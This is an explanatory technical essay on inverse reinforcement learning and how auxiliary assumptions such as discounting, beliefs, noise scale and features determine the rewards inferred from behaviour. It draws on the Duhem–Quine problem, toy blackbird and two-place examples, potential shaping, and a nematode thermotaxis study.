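# How auxiliary assumptions shape the rewards inferred from behaviour

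## Rewards, auxiliary assumptions and the Duhem–Quine problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent can be a worm, a mouse, a commuter or a robot. An analyst searches for reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world (or to each state and action together), and the agent tries to accumulate this reward. Economists independently developed a closely related method, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that their mathematics is nearly the same.

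A reward function does not predict behaviour on its own. To get from "this bird prefers berries" to "this bird will fly to the hedge", we also need premises about how far away the hedge is, how far ahead the bird looks and what it knows. An auxiliary assumption is any premise, other than the reward hypothesis, that we need in order to derive a prediction about behaviour. A mistaken auxiliary assumption can make the inferred reward wrong without worsening the fit to the data. Philosophers of science call the general form of this difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who broadened it in 1951.

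### A blackbird's breakfast

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a world that moves in steps, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. These probabilities are called the transition dynamics. For example, a blackbird is on a fence post. There are worms on the lawn, one move away, and berries on a hedge three moves away, by way of the shed roof and the washing line. The states are the places where the bird can be, and the actions are its options. For simplicity, it has a real choice only on the post, where it sets off for the lawn or for the hedge. A flight to the lawn always ends on the lawn, while the last move towards the hedge ends at a hedge full of berries with probability 0.8 and at a hedge that other birds have stripped with probability 0.2.

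The reward is 1 for worms, 2 for berries and 0 for everything else, and the morning ends when the bird eats. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, berries that arrive on the third move come two steps later than worms that arrive on the first, so they count for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of their full worth. The value of an action is the total discounted reward that the bird can expect if it takes that action and then does as well as it can. The lawn has a value of 1 and the hedge has a value of 0.81 × 0.8 × 2, or about 1.30, so a bird that maximises value flies to the hedge.

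For larger problems the same reasoning goes into an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, p is the transition dynamics, and the sum is over every possible next state s′. The value of a state is the best available combination of immediate reward and discounted future value.

A policy is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. The blackbird's policy on the post is to choose the hedge every time. An observer who watches the bird for years in this one garden can learn its policy to any precision she likes, after which she can learn nothing more from its behaviour there. But the policy depends on everything in the sum. If γ is lowered to 0.6, the value of the hedge drops to 0.36 × 0.8 × 2, about 0.58, and a bird with the same tastes eats worms.

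### Running the sum backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and infers the reward. If the bird flies to the hedge and worms are worth 1 to it, the minimum value we can infer for berries depends on what we assume about the discount factor γ and the bird's belief about the chance of finding berries. With γ at 0.9 and the chance of berries at 0.8, berries must be worth more than 1.54. With γ at 0.6 and the same chance, they must be worth more than 3.47. If γ is 0.9 but the bird puts the chance at only 0.4, they must be worth more than 3.09.

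Scientists accept this because a reward, if they can infer one, is more useful than a policy. Rawat and Rust quote two motives from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that launched the field: modelling how animals and people learn, and building artificial agents that behave well. Its abstract describes finding the reward function "being optimized by a natural system". How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on the motive. Someone who wants to know what a skilled driver is after cares mainly about whether the reward matches the driver's real aims. That match need not matter to someone who wants a robot to copy the driver, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, so long as the robot copies the driver well.

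Inferred rewards can also help predict behaviour when circumstances change. A policy learned in one garden is of little use once the hedge has moved, but a preference for berries should still apply. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely varied the tax by much, so past behaviour provides no direct evidence of how Danes would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish households' preferences about cars, then computed how households with those preferences would behave under other tax rates. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on the inferred preferences, which in turn depend on the auxiliary assumptions.

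### What a reward needs before it predicts anything

A feature is a property of a state or action on which the analyst lets the reward depend. If food is the only feature, every reason the blackbird has for visiting the hedge must be counted as a preference for berries. But the hedge also gives cover from cats. If the analyst adds cover as a feature, some of the apparent preference for berries may turn out to be a preference for safety.

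The transition dynamics specify the consequences of each action, and the analyst must also assume which actions the agent can take. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the agent, Steinhardt and Evans observe that an analyst who wrongly assumes an agent can perform an action may conclude that the agent values not performing it. For example, if a blackbird can't reach berries because its wing is damaged, an analyst who assumes it can fly may infer that it dislikes berries.

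An agent's planning horizon is the number of steps ahead it takes into account. An analyst can set it as a fixed limit or leave it to the discount factor. If a blackbird looks only two moves ahead and the berries are further away than that, no berry reward, however large, would send it to the hedge. With people, the difficulty is often that the plan is long and the observer sees too little of it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does dull work for 99 days for the sake of something important on day 100. A model on which this person simply enjoys dull work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. The true account, which includes the plan, predicts all 100, but small errors in its details can lower its accuracy below 99 per cent. Choosing between the models by predictive accuracy would then favour the wrong reward.

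A model of discounting must assume a shape as well as a rate. An agent with a constant γ plans consistently, whereas one that discounts hyperbolically, with impatience steepest over the shortest delays, makes plans that it drops when the time comes. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it to the last possible day. They fixed the disutility of the work at 1 and inferred how much she values finishing. After six days of delay, a model that assumed optimal planning with some random noise assigned a very high probability to her valuing finishing at less than 1. When she did finish, that model treated the whole episode as noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had begun. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

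The analyst must also assume something about what the agent knows. The common default is rational expectations, the assumption that the agent's beliefs about transitions match the true dynamics. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An analyst who assumes the person knew it was closed has to conclude that they wanted a walk.

The last assumption is the behavioural model, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. In the simplest model, exact optimisation, the agent always takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the blackbird picks the hedge on 70 mornings in 100. An exact optimiser would mix like that only if lawn and hedge were worth exactly the same, which puts berries at 1.54. Most analysts prefer softmax choice, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. Under softmax choice, the hedge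 is worth more than the lawn by σ × ln(70/30), or about 0.85σ, where σ measures how noisy the bird's choices are. Berries are then worth 2.0 if σ is 0.35 and 2.9 if σ is 1. Researchers also disagree about what the noise is. According to Rawat and Rust, economists treat it as passing wants that the agent feels and the observer cannot see, while early Bayesian work in machine learning treated it as error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a behavioural model for people is unlikely to be free of mistakes, except perhaps in narrow domains.

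### Duhem's light and Quine's web

Duhem's example came from optics. Some physicists held that light is a stream of particles, and others that it is a wave in a mechanical medium. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds, and physicists concluded from the result that light travels faster in air. On Duhem's reading, François Arago thought this conclusively refuted the particle theory.

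Duhem disagreed. Nobody can deduce the speed of light in water solely from the claim that light consists of particles. The deduction also needs an assumption about how water acts on those particles, along with the rest of the theory that Newton and his successors had built up. Foucault's result counted against this whole set of hypotheses. When a prediction fails, a physicist learns that at least one of the hypotheses behind it is wrong, but not which one. Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle theory of optics that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared enough to do so.

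The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes how astronomers faced the same choice when Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. They kept the mechanics and dropped the auxiliary assumption that the sun has only seven planets, and their search for an eighth led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also came out wrong, they again posited a new planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and only general relativity later explained the orbit satisfactorily. Astronomers could not tell from the orbital errors alone whether a planet was missing or the theory was wrong.

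Duhem meant his argument to apply to physics. Quine extended it to everything that anyone believes, in a 1951 attack on the idea that some truths hold purely by definition. He described beliefs as a web that touches experience only at the edges, and argued that experience bears on the web as a whole. If I believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street and then see none, I can give up that belief, but I can also decide that I am on another street, that I am wrong about how brick looks, or, as a last resort, that I am hallucinating. Quine thought some of these responses more sensible than others, and that people prefer whichever revision disturbs the web least. He also thought that one could keep any belief by adjusting enough of the others, though critics such as Larry Laudan replied that being able to keep a belief is not the same as having good reason to.

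Reward inference needs only a modest version of the Duhem–Quine thesis. When a hypothesis about blackbirds fails a test, we may need to revise the reward or any of the half-dozen auxiliary assumptions above, but not logic itself.

### Two kinds of underdetermination in one garden

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two problems that Duhem and Quine tended to conflate. Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails. Because scientists test a set of beliefs jointly, the failure does not show which of them is false. In contrastive underdetermination, two or more rival hypotheses fit all the evidence equally well. The encyclopedia gives a simple example of this second problem. If I know that you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, I can tell that you didn't buy six oranges, but not whether you bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six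 apples. Duhem saw this problem too. Even if Foucault had refuted the particle theory of light outright, that would not have established the wave theory, since light might be neither: "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?"

Solving one problem does not solve the other. We can know which hypothesis to blame for a failure without knowing how many others would fit the evidence. Even when only one theory fits the current evidence, we still need a way to decide what to blame if it later fails.

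The garden example shows both. Suppose the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9, a chance of 0.8 and berries worth 2. The gardener then takes down the washing line, and the trip to the hedge now takes four moves. The analyst calculates that the hedge is still worth more than the lawn, 1.17 to 1, but the bird eats worms. As in the cases Duhem described, the failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The berries may be worth only 1.6. Or they may be worth 2 and the discount factor is 0.82, or the bird looks exactly three moves ahead, or it saw the gardener at work and thinks the berries have gone. Each explanation fits the new morning and all the earlier ones, but only the first changes the analyst's account of what the bird wants.

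The same freedom produces ties even when no prediction has failed. A bird for which berries are worth 2, with a discount factor of 0.9, will fly to a hedge up to five moves away but not to one six moves away. A bird for which berries are worth 5, with a discount factor of 0.73, does the same. The second bird values berries two and a half times as much, but no experiment that varies only the distance can tell the two apart. Philosophers could put this under either heading. It is a contrastive tie between packages of reward and auxiliaries. It arises because a change in the reward can be offset by a change in the auxiliaries, which is also why blame is so hard to assign after a failed prediction.

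Some rewards remain tied even when every auxiliary assumption is fixed at its true value. For example, the bird goes to a hedge three moves away whether the berries there are worth 2 or 5. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ties that experiments can break from those that no experiment can, which it calls representational unidentifiability. If an agent optimises exactly and goes on acting for ever, multiplying all its rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, changes none of its choices in any environment. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars and don't think it matters much. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good for the agent.

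Amin and Singh use the term "experimental unidentifiability" for ties between rewards that hold only because the observer has seen too few environments. A bird that values berries at 2 and one that values them at 5 behave the same when the hedge is three moves away. But with the discount factor fixed at 0.9, the first gives up on a hedge six moves away, while the second doesn't give up until the hedge is fifteen moves away. Potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the policy unchanged while the dynamics and discount factor stay fixed, creates subtler ties. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can impose any transition dynamics needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward, up to its units and zero point, for any agent whose reward is not constant.

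That result is strong, but its proof relies on the auxiliary assumptions that the mouse behaves optimally in every new maze, that its reward stays the same from maze to maze, and that the experimenter knows its discount factor. An experimenter who is unsure of the discount factor and only moves the hedge back still cannot tell apart the two birds that both give up at six moves.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning make the same distinction without the philosophers' vocabulary. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one challenge is that behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous, and another is that the inference must assume a specific behavioural model, which may be wrong.

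### Wanting without believing

The chance of berries and the worth of berries enter the blackbird's calculation only as a product. A chance of 0.8 and a worth of 2 give 1.6, as do a chance of 0.4 and a worth of 4. If the chance stands for what the bird believes, we cannot tell from its behaviour on the fence post whether it is confident of finding berries and likes them mildly, or is doubtful and likes them a lot.

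Philosophers of mind debated this problem, without the mathematics, decades before inverse reinforcement learning. Some behaviourists had tried to define a mental state by the behaviour it disposes a person to. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts*, both objected that a belief has no behaviour of its own. A man who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella if he wants to stay dry, but leaves it at home if he wants to get wet. Likewise, a man who wants to stay dry won't take an umbrella if he thinks the sun is out. A definition of belief in terms of behaviour therefore has to mention desire, and a definition of desire has to mention belief, so neither can be defined by behaviour alone. Donald Davidson took this further in "Mental Events" (1970), arguing that beliefs and desires lead to action only through further beliefs and desires, and that there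 is no end to the list of those that might interfere.

Steinhardt and Evans point out that human actions depend on preferences and beliefs, and that nobody observes either directly. One of their examples is a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may think that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want the side effects, and each explanation leads to a different conclusion about her preferences. Rawat and Rust say that, without further restrictions, no policy determines rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. The restriction economists use most often is rational expectations, which Rawat and Rust call a strong one. In the blackbird example, it means assuming that the bird gives the berries a 0.8 probability of being there because they are there on 80 mornings in 100, whether or not the bird has visited the hedge often enough to know.

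## A two-place example in which many rewards fit the same choices

An animal lives in a world with two places, A and B. When it is at A, it stays for another step 20 per cent of the time and goes to B 80 per cent of the time. From B it always returns to A. We might guess that it likes B. To find out how much, we need an equation that recovers rewards from choices, but that equation has many solutions.

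### From choices back to rewards

Assume softmax choice, and write Q(s, a) for the long-run value of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state, weighted by the transition probabilities. If the noise scale σ is 1, the policy is

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

where the sum runs over every action b that is available in s. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives this rule in two ways. In the economists' version, the agent's passing wants are random bonuses, one for each action at each step, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the formula gives the choice probabilities. In the machine-learning version there are no hidden bonuses, but the agent gets some extra reward for keeping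 its choices varied. Kang proves that both versions lead to the same values and the same policy, so no record of states and actions can tell them apart.

In both versions the value of a state is V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, b), which replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation. It is a little larger than the maximum wherever the agent has more than one action, because an agent whose wants fluctuate benefits from having a choice.

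The denominator of the policy is just exp V(s), so taking logarithms gives

ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

and substituting the definition of Q gives

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The analyst observes π and assumes γ and the transition dynamics. The only remaining unknown is V, and the policy contains no information about it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for any discount factor below 1, any dynamics and any number V(s) for each state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy with those values, and the equation gives that reward. Their only condition on the policy is that it gives every action a positive probability.

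If r has the form above, then r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] equals ln π(a | s) + V(s). The choice probabilities sum to 1, so exponentiating this expression and summing over the actions gives exp V(s). V therefore satisfies the equation that defines the value of a state. Kang shows that this equation has only one solution, so V is the value function for that reward, and the resulting policy is π. An analyst could therefore be wrong about the discount factor, the dynamics and the values all together, and still reproduce how often the animal makes each choice.

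### How much does the animal like B?

Suppose that being at B brings a reward R and that both actions at A bring 0. The identity then gives one equation for each thing the animal can do:

- staying at A: 0 = ln 0.2 + V(A) − γV(A)
- going to B: 0 = ln 0.8 + V(A) − γV(B)
- returning from B: R = V(B) − γV(A)

(The last line has no logarithm because the animal always returns, and ln 1 is 0.) The equation for staying gives V(A) = ln 5 / (1 − γ). Subtracting it from the equation for going gives V(B) − V(A) = ln 4 / γ. Put both into the last line and

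R = ln 5 + ln 4 / γ

V(A) is the value of receiving ln 5 at every step for ever, so a step at B has to match that before B has any advantage. The ln 4 makes the odds four to one in favour of going, and it is divided by γ because the reward arrives one step after the choice.

R is 3.15 when γ is 0.9, 4.38 when γ is 0.5, and 15.5 when γ is 0.1. A very impatient animal has to like B almost five times as much as a patient one does to make the trip equally often.

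Now suppose that the trip always succeeds but that the animal doesn't know this. It believes that it will reach B with probability q and will otherwise find itself still at A. The same steps give

R = ln 5 + ln 4 / (γq)

The discount factor γ and the belief q enter only as a product, so the choices can't distinguish impatience from pessimism. An animal with γ at 0.5 that is certain the trip will succeed needs a reward of 4.38, and so does an animal with γ at 0.9 that gives the trip five chances in nine. Assuming rational expectations would distinguish them by setting q to 1, but the 80 per cent figure doesn't support that assumption.

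The noise scale is another free choice. If σ is 2 instead of 1, every inferred reward doubles, so R at γ = 0.9 becomes 6.30. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) sets the scale to 1 by convention, since it cannot be separated from the size of the rewards using choices alone. A reward of 3.15 is therefore 3.15 times this animal's noise scale. If another animal's reward for B comes out at 6.30, it may like B twice as much or it may be half as noisy.

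The inferred reward also depends on whether the animal takes its own noise into account when it plans. The formulas above assume that it does. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, does not. Rawat and Rust point out that it puts the values of an exact optimiser into the softmax rule. If the animal plans as if it will always take the better action, and then sometimes slips, the same choices imply R = ln 4 + ln 4 / γ. At γ = 0.9 this gives 2.93 instead of 3.15. The gap is small here, but the observed choices don't determine which number is right.

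### Or how much does it dislike A?

So far only B has carried a reward. Suppose instead that B is worth nothing, setting off is worth nothing, and each decision to stay at A has a cost c. The identity now gives

c = ln 5 − ln 1.25 / (1 + γ)

which is 1.49 at γ = 0.9. This fits the 80 per cent exactly as well as before. The animal has no interest in B at all, and goes there because B isn't A. The discount factor, which changed R almost fivefold, now hardly matters: the cost is 1.46 at γ = 0.5 and 1.41 at γ = 0.1, because the animal pays for staying at once and has little need to look ahead.

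Which of these two readings the analyst reaches depends on the features that the reward can use. If the reward can depend only on where the animal is, the analyst will infer attraction to B. The aversion reading needs a reward that distinguishes staying at A from leaving it. A similar problem arises in studies of human travel. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work that infers travellers' preferences from their movements, warns that an apparent preference for staying at home may instead reflect childcare, transport that the person cannot use, or activities that the analyst left out of the model.

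The simplest solution sets V to 0 everywhere. The identity then reduces to r(s, a) = ln π(a | s), so the reward is −1.61 for staying at A, −0.22 for going to B, and 0 for returning from B. Because every future value is 0, this works for any discount factor and any dynamics. Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator. It is formally a reward function and fits the choices perfectly, but it only restates the policy on a logarithmic scale. Cao and colleagues note that a common form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning takes the probability of an action to be proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which they read as a tacit assumption that the agent is myopic.

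These rewards agree on how much better one policy is than another. Take γ to be 0.9 and compare an animal that always goes with one that always stays, starting from A and ignoring the noise. Under attraction to B, always going is worth 14.92 and always staying is worth 0. Under aversion to A, always going is worth 0 and always staying is worth −14.92. Under the trivial solution, the figures are −1.17 and −16.09. The difference is 14.92 in every case. Van der Laan and colleagues prove the general result that, with the discount factor and the dynamics fixed, the logarithm of the observed policy determines the difference in value between policies, even though the reward remains unknown. So an analyst can work out how much an animal would lose by behaving differently in the same world without deciding whether it likes B or dislikes A. The answer still depends on the discount factor, and at γ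 = 0.5 the difference is only 2.92.

### Potential shaping

The trade between these rewards is called potential shaping, and the idea comes from work on training machines. Training by reward is slow if the reward comes only at the end of a long task, so engineers add smaller rewards along the way, but the added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts that they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

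Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The cyclist would then gain by approaching the goal and lose by turning back. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why this cannot change the best policy. When we add up the discounted bonuses along a path, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only −Φ of the starting state. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

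A deposit works the same way. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the animal loses 9 in reward whenever it sets off for B and gains 10 when it is there. The 10 comes one step later, so it is worth 9 at the moment of choice. This cancels the loss, and the animal goes to B as often as before. Its choices alone would not show whether the deposit was 9, 900 or nothing. In the formula, A has a potential of 0 and B has −10. Potentials of −14.92 at A and −16.58 at B turn a reward that expresses aversion to A into one that expresses attraction to B.

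Ng and colleagues proved their theorem for agents that optimise exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that it also holds for softmax choice, because shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), and softmax choice depends only on differences between Q-values. The reward-recovery identity is a case of shaping. If the potential is the animal's own value function V, the shaped reward is r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s), which is ln π(a | s). Klassen remarks that a potential of this kind would make learning easy, because the value of every state becomes 0 and the agent no longer has to look ahead. For someone inferring the reward, this means that a forward-looking agent and a myopic one can make identical choices.

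The 1999 paper also claims that shaping is the only safe kind of addition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits this claim to cases where the optimal policies must be preserved without further assumptions about the transitions or the rewards, and it makes an exception for changes of unit and zero point. In a single known world, many more rewards can explain the choices of an exact optimiser. If our animal went to B every time, any positive reward at B would explain it. Softmax choice narrows the range, because the animal stays 20 per cent of the time and that rate indicates how close the decision was. Van der Laan and colleagues state that, for a softmax agent with known dynamics, discount factor and noise scale, the rewards that fit are exactly the shaped versions of the true one.

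Ng and colleagues attach the bonus to the move the agent actually makes, so shaping leaves the best choices unchanged under any dynamics. Inverse reinforcement learning usually returns one number for each state and action, averaged over next states. If the dynamics change, that average is out of date, which can make predictions wrong. Suppose the trip to B now takes two steps and the deposit is still 9. The refund of 10 is worth only 8.1 at departure, so the animal loses 0.9 on each trip and will go less often.

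### Counting the unknowns

With |S| states and |A| actions in each, a complete account of the agent has one discount factor, |S||A| rewards and |S||A|(|S| − 1) transition probabilities. Each state and action has one fewer unknown transition probability than there are states, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The total is 1 + |S|²|A| unknowns. The policy gives only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, because the choice probabilities in each state must also add up to 1. In a maze with 100 places and four actions in each, an analyst would have 300 numbers from which to work out 40,001. Rawat and Rust count slightly differently and reach the same conclusion. Our animal has two actions at A and one at B, so there are seven unknowns: three rewards, three transition probabilities and a discount factor. The analyst has one number, the 80 per cent, from which to work them out.

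An analyst can shorten the list of unknowns by watching where each action leads and estimating the real transition probabilities. If she assumes rational expectations, she can use these as the animal's beliefs. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known, because recovering it from choices requires further assumptions or data. The maze then has 400 unknown rewards, and the choices give only 300 numbers. Cao and colleagues point out that the choices are always one number short for each state, and that the missing numbers are the values V(s). In the two-place world there are three rewards, one number from the choices and two missing values, V(A) and V(B).

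Economists usually make up the shortfall by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the classical choice, which is to set that reward to zero. Our animal has only one action at B, so its reward there must be zero. At A the analyst has to choose which action gets zero. If staying is worth zero, then setting off is worth ln 4 + γ ln 5, or 2.83 at γ = 0.9, and the animal enjoys travel. If setting off is worth zero, then staying is worth −1.49 and the animal dislikes being at A. Sometimes there is a good reason to choose a particular action, as when a customer can walk out of a shop and plausibly gets nothing by doing so. Rawat and Rust nevertheless call the assumption "far from innocuous", since setting the wrong action's reward to zero produces incorrect rewards that still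 fit the behaviour perfectly.

### One more step on the way to B

If B is worth 3.15 and the animal is otherwise as described, it will go to B 80 per cent of the time if γ is 0.9, 72 per cent if γ is 0.5 and 56 per cent if γ is 0.1. Once the auxiliary assumptions are fixed as well, the reward yields definite predictions. We can compare these predictions by changing the world so that the outward trip from A to B passes through a stopping place, M. At M the animal can only carry on, and it receives a reward of 0. The return trip still takes one step.

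Each reading keeps the reward and the discount factor that it had before. For attraction to B, the value of going is now γ²R + γ³V(A), because B is two steps away and A is three, while the value of staying is still γV(A). With γ at 0.9 and R at 3.15, V(A) drops from 16.09 to 10.92. Going is then ahead of staying by 0.68, which gives odds of about two to one. The other readings go through the same calculation:

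| What the animal wants | γ | Short trip | Long trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is worth 3.15 | 0.9 | 80% | 66% |
| B is worth 4.38 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| B is worth 15.5 | 0.1 | 80% | 52% |
| Staying at A costs 1.49 | 0.9 | 80% | 79% |
| The trivial solution, ln π | any | 80% | 80% |

All five rewards fit the original choices perfectly, but putting B one step further away spreads their predictions over 28 percentage points. An animal that only wants to get away from A barely changes its behaviour. The trivial solution predicts no change, because it describes an animal that doesn't look ahead. Rawat and Rust point out that, in general, rewards that are equivalent under one set of transition probabilities can imply different behaviour under another. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different settings can determine the reward up to a constant if the dynamics and discount factors are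 known.

The longer trip can even separate impatience from pessimism, but to predict the pessimistic animal's choices the analyst has to assume where it expects the trip to fail, which the short trip did not require. On the short trip, a pessimistic animal with γ at 0.9 and a reward of 4.38, which gives the trip five chances in nine of succeeding, was indistinguishable from a confident but impatient animal with γ at 0.5. On the longer trip, the pessimistic animal sets off on 70 per cent of occasions if it expects to fail on the way to M, and on 64 per cent if it expects to reach M and then end up back at A. The impatient animal sets off on 60 per cent.

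Setting the reward at M to zero adds another assumption. On the short trip, rewards of 0 at A and 3.15 at B lead to the same choices as rewards of −3.15 at A and 0 at B, provided the animal receives the reward at A whether it then stays or goes. The second set is the first with 3.15 subtracted everywhere, which never affects choices. But a reward of zero makes M as good as A in the first version and as good as B in the second. At γ = 0.9, the animal therefore sets off on 66 per cent of occasions in the first version and 87 per cent in the second.

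Even if the animal goes 60 per cent of the time, as the impatient reading predicts, an analyst who is convinced that it is patient can keep both the 3.15 and the 0.9 by assuming that passing through M reduces its reward by 0.64.

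## Worms on a temperature gradient: what the animal is assumed to sense

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a soil worm about a millimetre long that remembers the temperature it grew up at. On a plate that is cool at one end and warm at the other, a worm that had plenty of food at 20°C crawls towards that temperature, while one that went hungry at 20°C crawls away from it. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) tried to infer how the worms do this without a map of the plate. As far as they knew, nobody had used inverse reinforcement learning on a freely moving animal before.

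In each assay, the team put 80–150 worms, raised at 20°C, in the middle of an agar plate and tracked them for 60 minutes. The plates ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C, so worms looking for 20°C had to move somewhere warmer, stay put or move somewhere cooler, respectively. Fed worms gathered around 20°C on all three kinds of plate. For every moment of each track, the team computed the worm's temperature, T, and its rate of change, dT.

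### Paying to change course

The tracks show where a worm went but not which actions it took. The team therefore used a model in which the agent directly chooses the probabilities of its next state. An idle agent moves according to its passive dynamics, p(s′ | s). It can replace these with other probabilities, π(s′ | s), but can't make impossible moves possible. The model penalises this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/p) over the moves the agent makes.

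*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin that is fair if the agent leaves it alone. Heads has a cost of 1, and biasing the coin also has a cost. Doing nothing has an average cost of 0.5 per toss, while ruling out heads altogether has a cost of ln 2, or 0.69. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when the agent biases the coin so that heads comes up 27 per cent of the time.

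In general, the best policy is

π(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s) exp v(s′)

where v is the value function, the total future reward minus the costs of control. Todorov calls the exponential of the value the desirability of a state. The values satisfy

exp v(s) = exp r(s) Σ p(s′ | s) exp v(s′)

which is linear in desirability, so these models are called linearly solvable. An analyst who knows v and p can rearrange the equation to get the reward:

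r(s) = v(s) − ln Σ p(s′ | s) exp v(s′)

Here the policy determines v up to a constant, and then the reward as well, whereas in the two-place world it contained no information about V. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010), which introduced the estimation method that the worm team adapted, presents this as an advantage for cognitive science and neuroscience. The model makes this possible by ruling out potential shaping, since the reward can depend only on the present state and the passive dynamics, which the analyst has to supply, already fix the penalty for every move.

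The worm model also has no discount factor. Dvijotham and Todorov point out that their method estimates values the same way whether or not the agent discounts, and that discounting changes only the final step from values to rewards. The discount factor therefore can't be inferred from the tracks here either.

### Building the worm

The team described a worm's state by T and dT alone. They left out its position because a worm can't tell where it is on the plate. They included dT because a pair of sensory neurons called AFD responds to changes in temperature. Good evidence for this response exists that doesn't depend on any inferred reward. According to the review *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli*, calcium in AFD rises with warming and falls with cooling. Researchers have seen this in crawling worms, immobilised worms and isolated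 neurons in culture.

For the passive dynamics, the team assumed that an idle worm's temperature T changes by the amount dT implies and that dT stays the same, both with Gaussian noise. They reasoned that a moving body can't turn at once. But the paper also says that the analyst can choose the passive distribution arbitrarily and that the mathematics didn't require a Gaussian. The team chose the widths of the noise by cross-validation, fitting the model to eight ninths of the data, testing its predictions on the remaining ninth, repeating this for each ninth, and keeping the widths that predicted best.

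They also assumed that the value function is smooth, since animals tend to act alike in similar states. They divided the range of T and dT into a grid and penalised differences in value between neighbouring cells, again using cross-validation to set the penalty's strength. The penalty cut the error by 88 per cent on artificial data with a known value function. But the artificial worms obeyed every other assumption of the model, so this tested the estimation method, not whether real worms fit the model.

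The penalty for departing from passive movement has a fixed form and a fixed weight of 1. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same penalty with an adjustable weight. This weight has the same role as the noise scale in the two-place world, so it matters when we compare groups of worms. If the penalty for steering is larger for hungry worms than for fed ones, fixing the weight at 1 for both groups will make the hungry worms' preferences look weaker than they are.

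### Directed and isothermal migration

The team presented their results mainly as maps of desirability, with T along one axis and dT along the other. For fed worms, desirability peaked at 20°C with dT at zero. A diagonal band ran through this peak, showing that warming was desirable below 20°C and cooling was desirable above it. The team called this directed migration. They called a second, horizontal band along dT = 0 isothermal migration, or movement along a line of constant temperature. Earlier researchers had seen worms crawl in circles on plates with concentric gradients, which supports this second pattern independently of the model.

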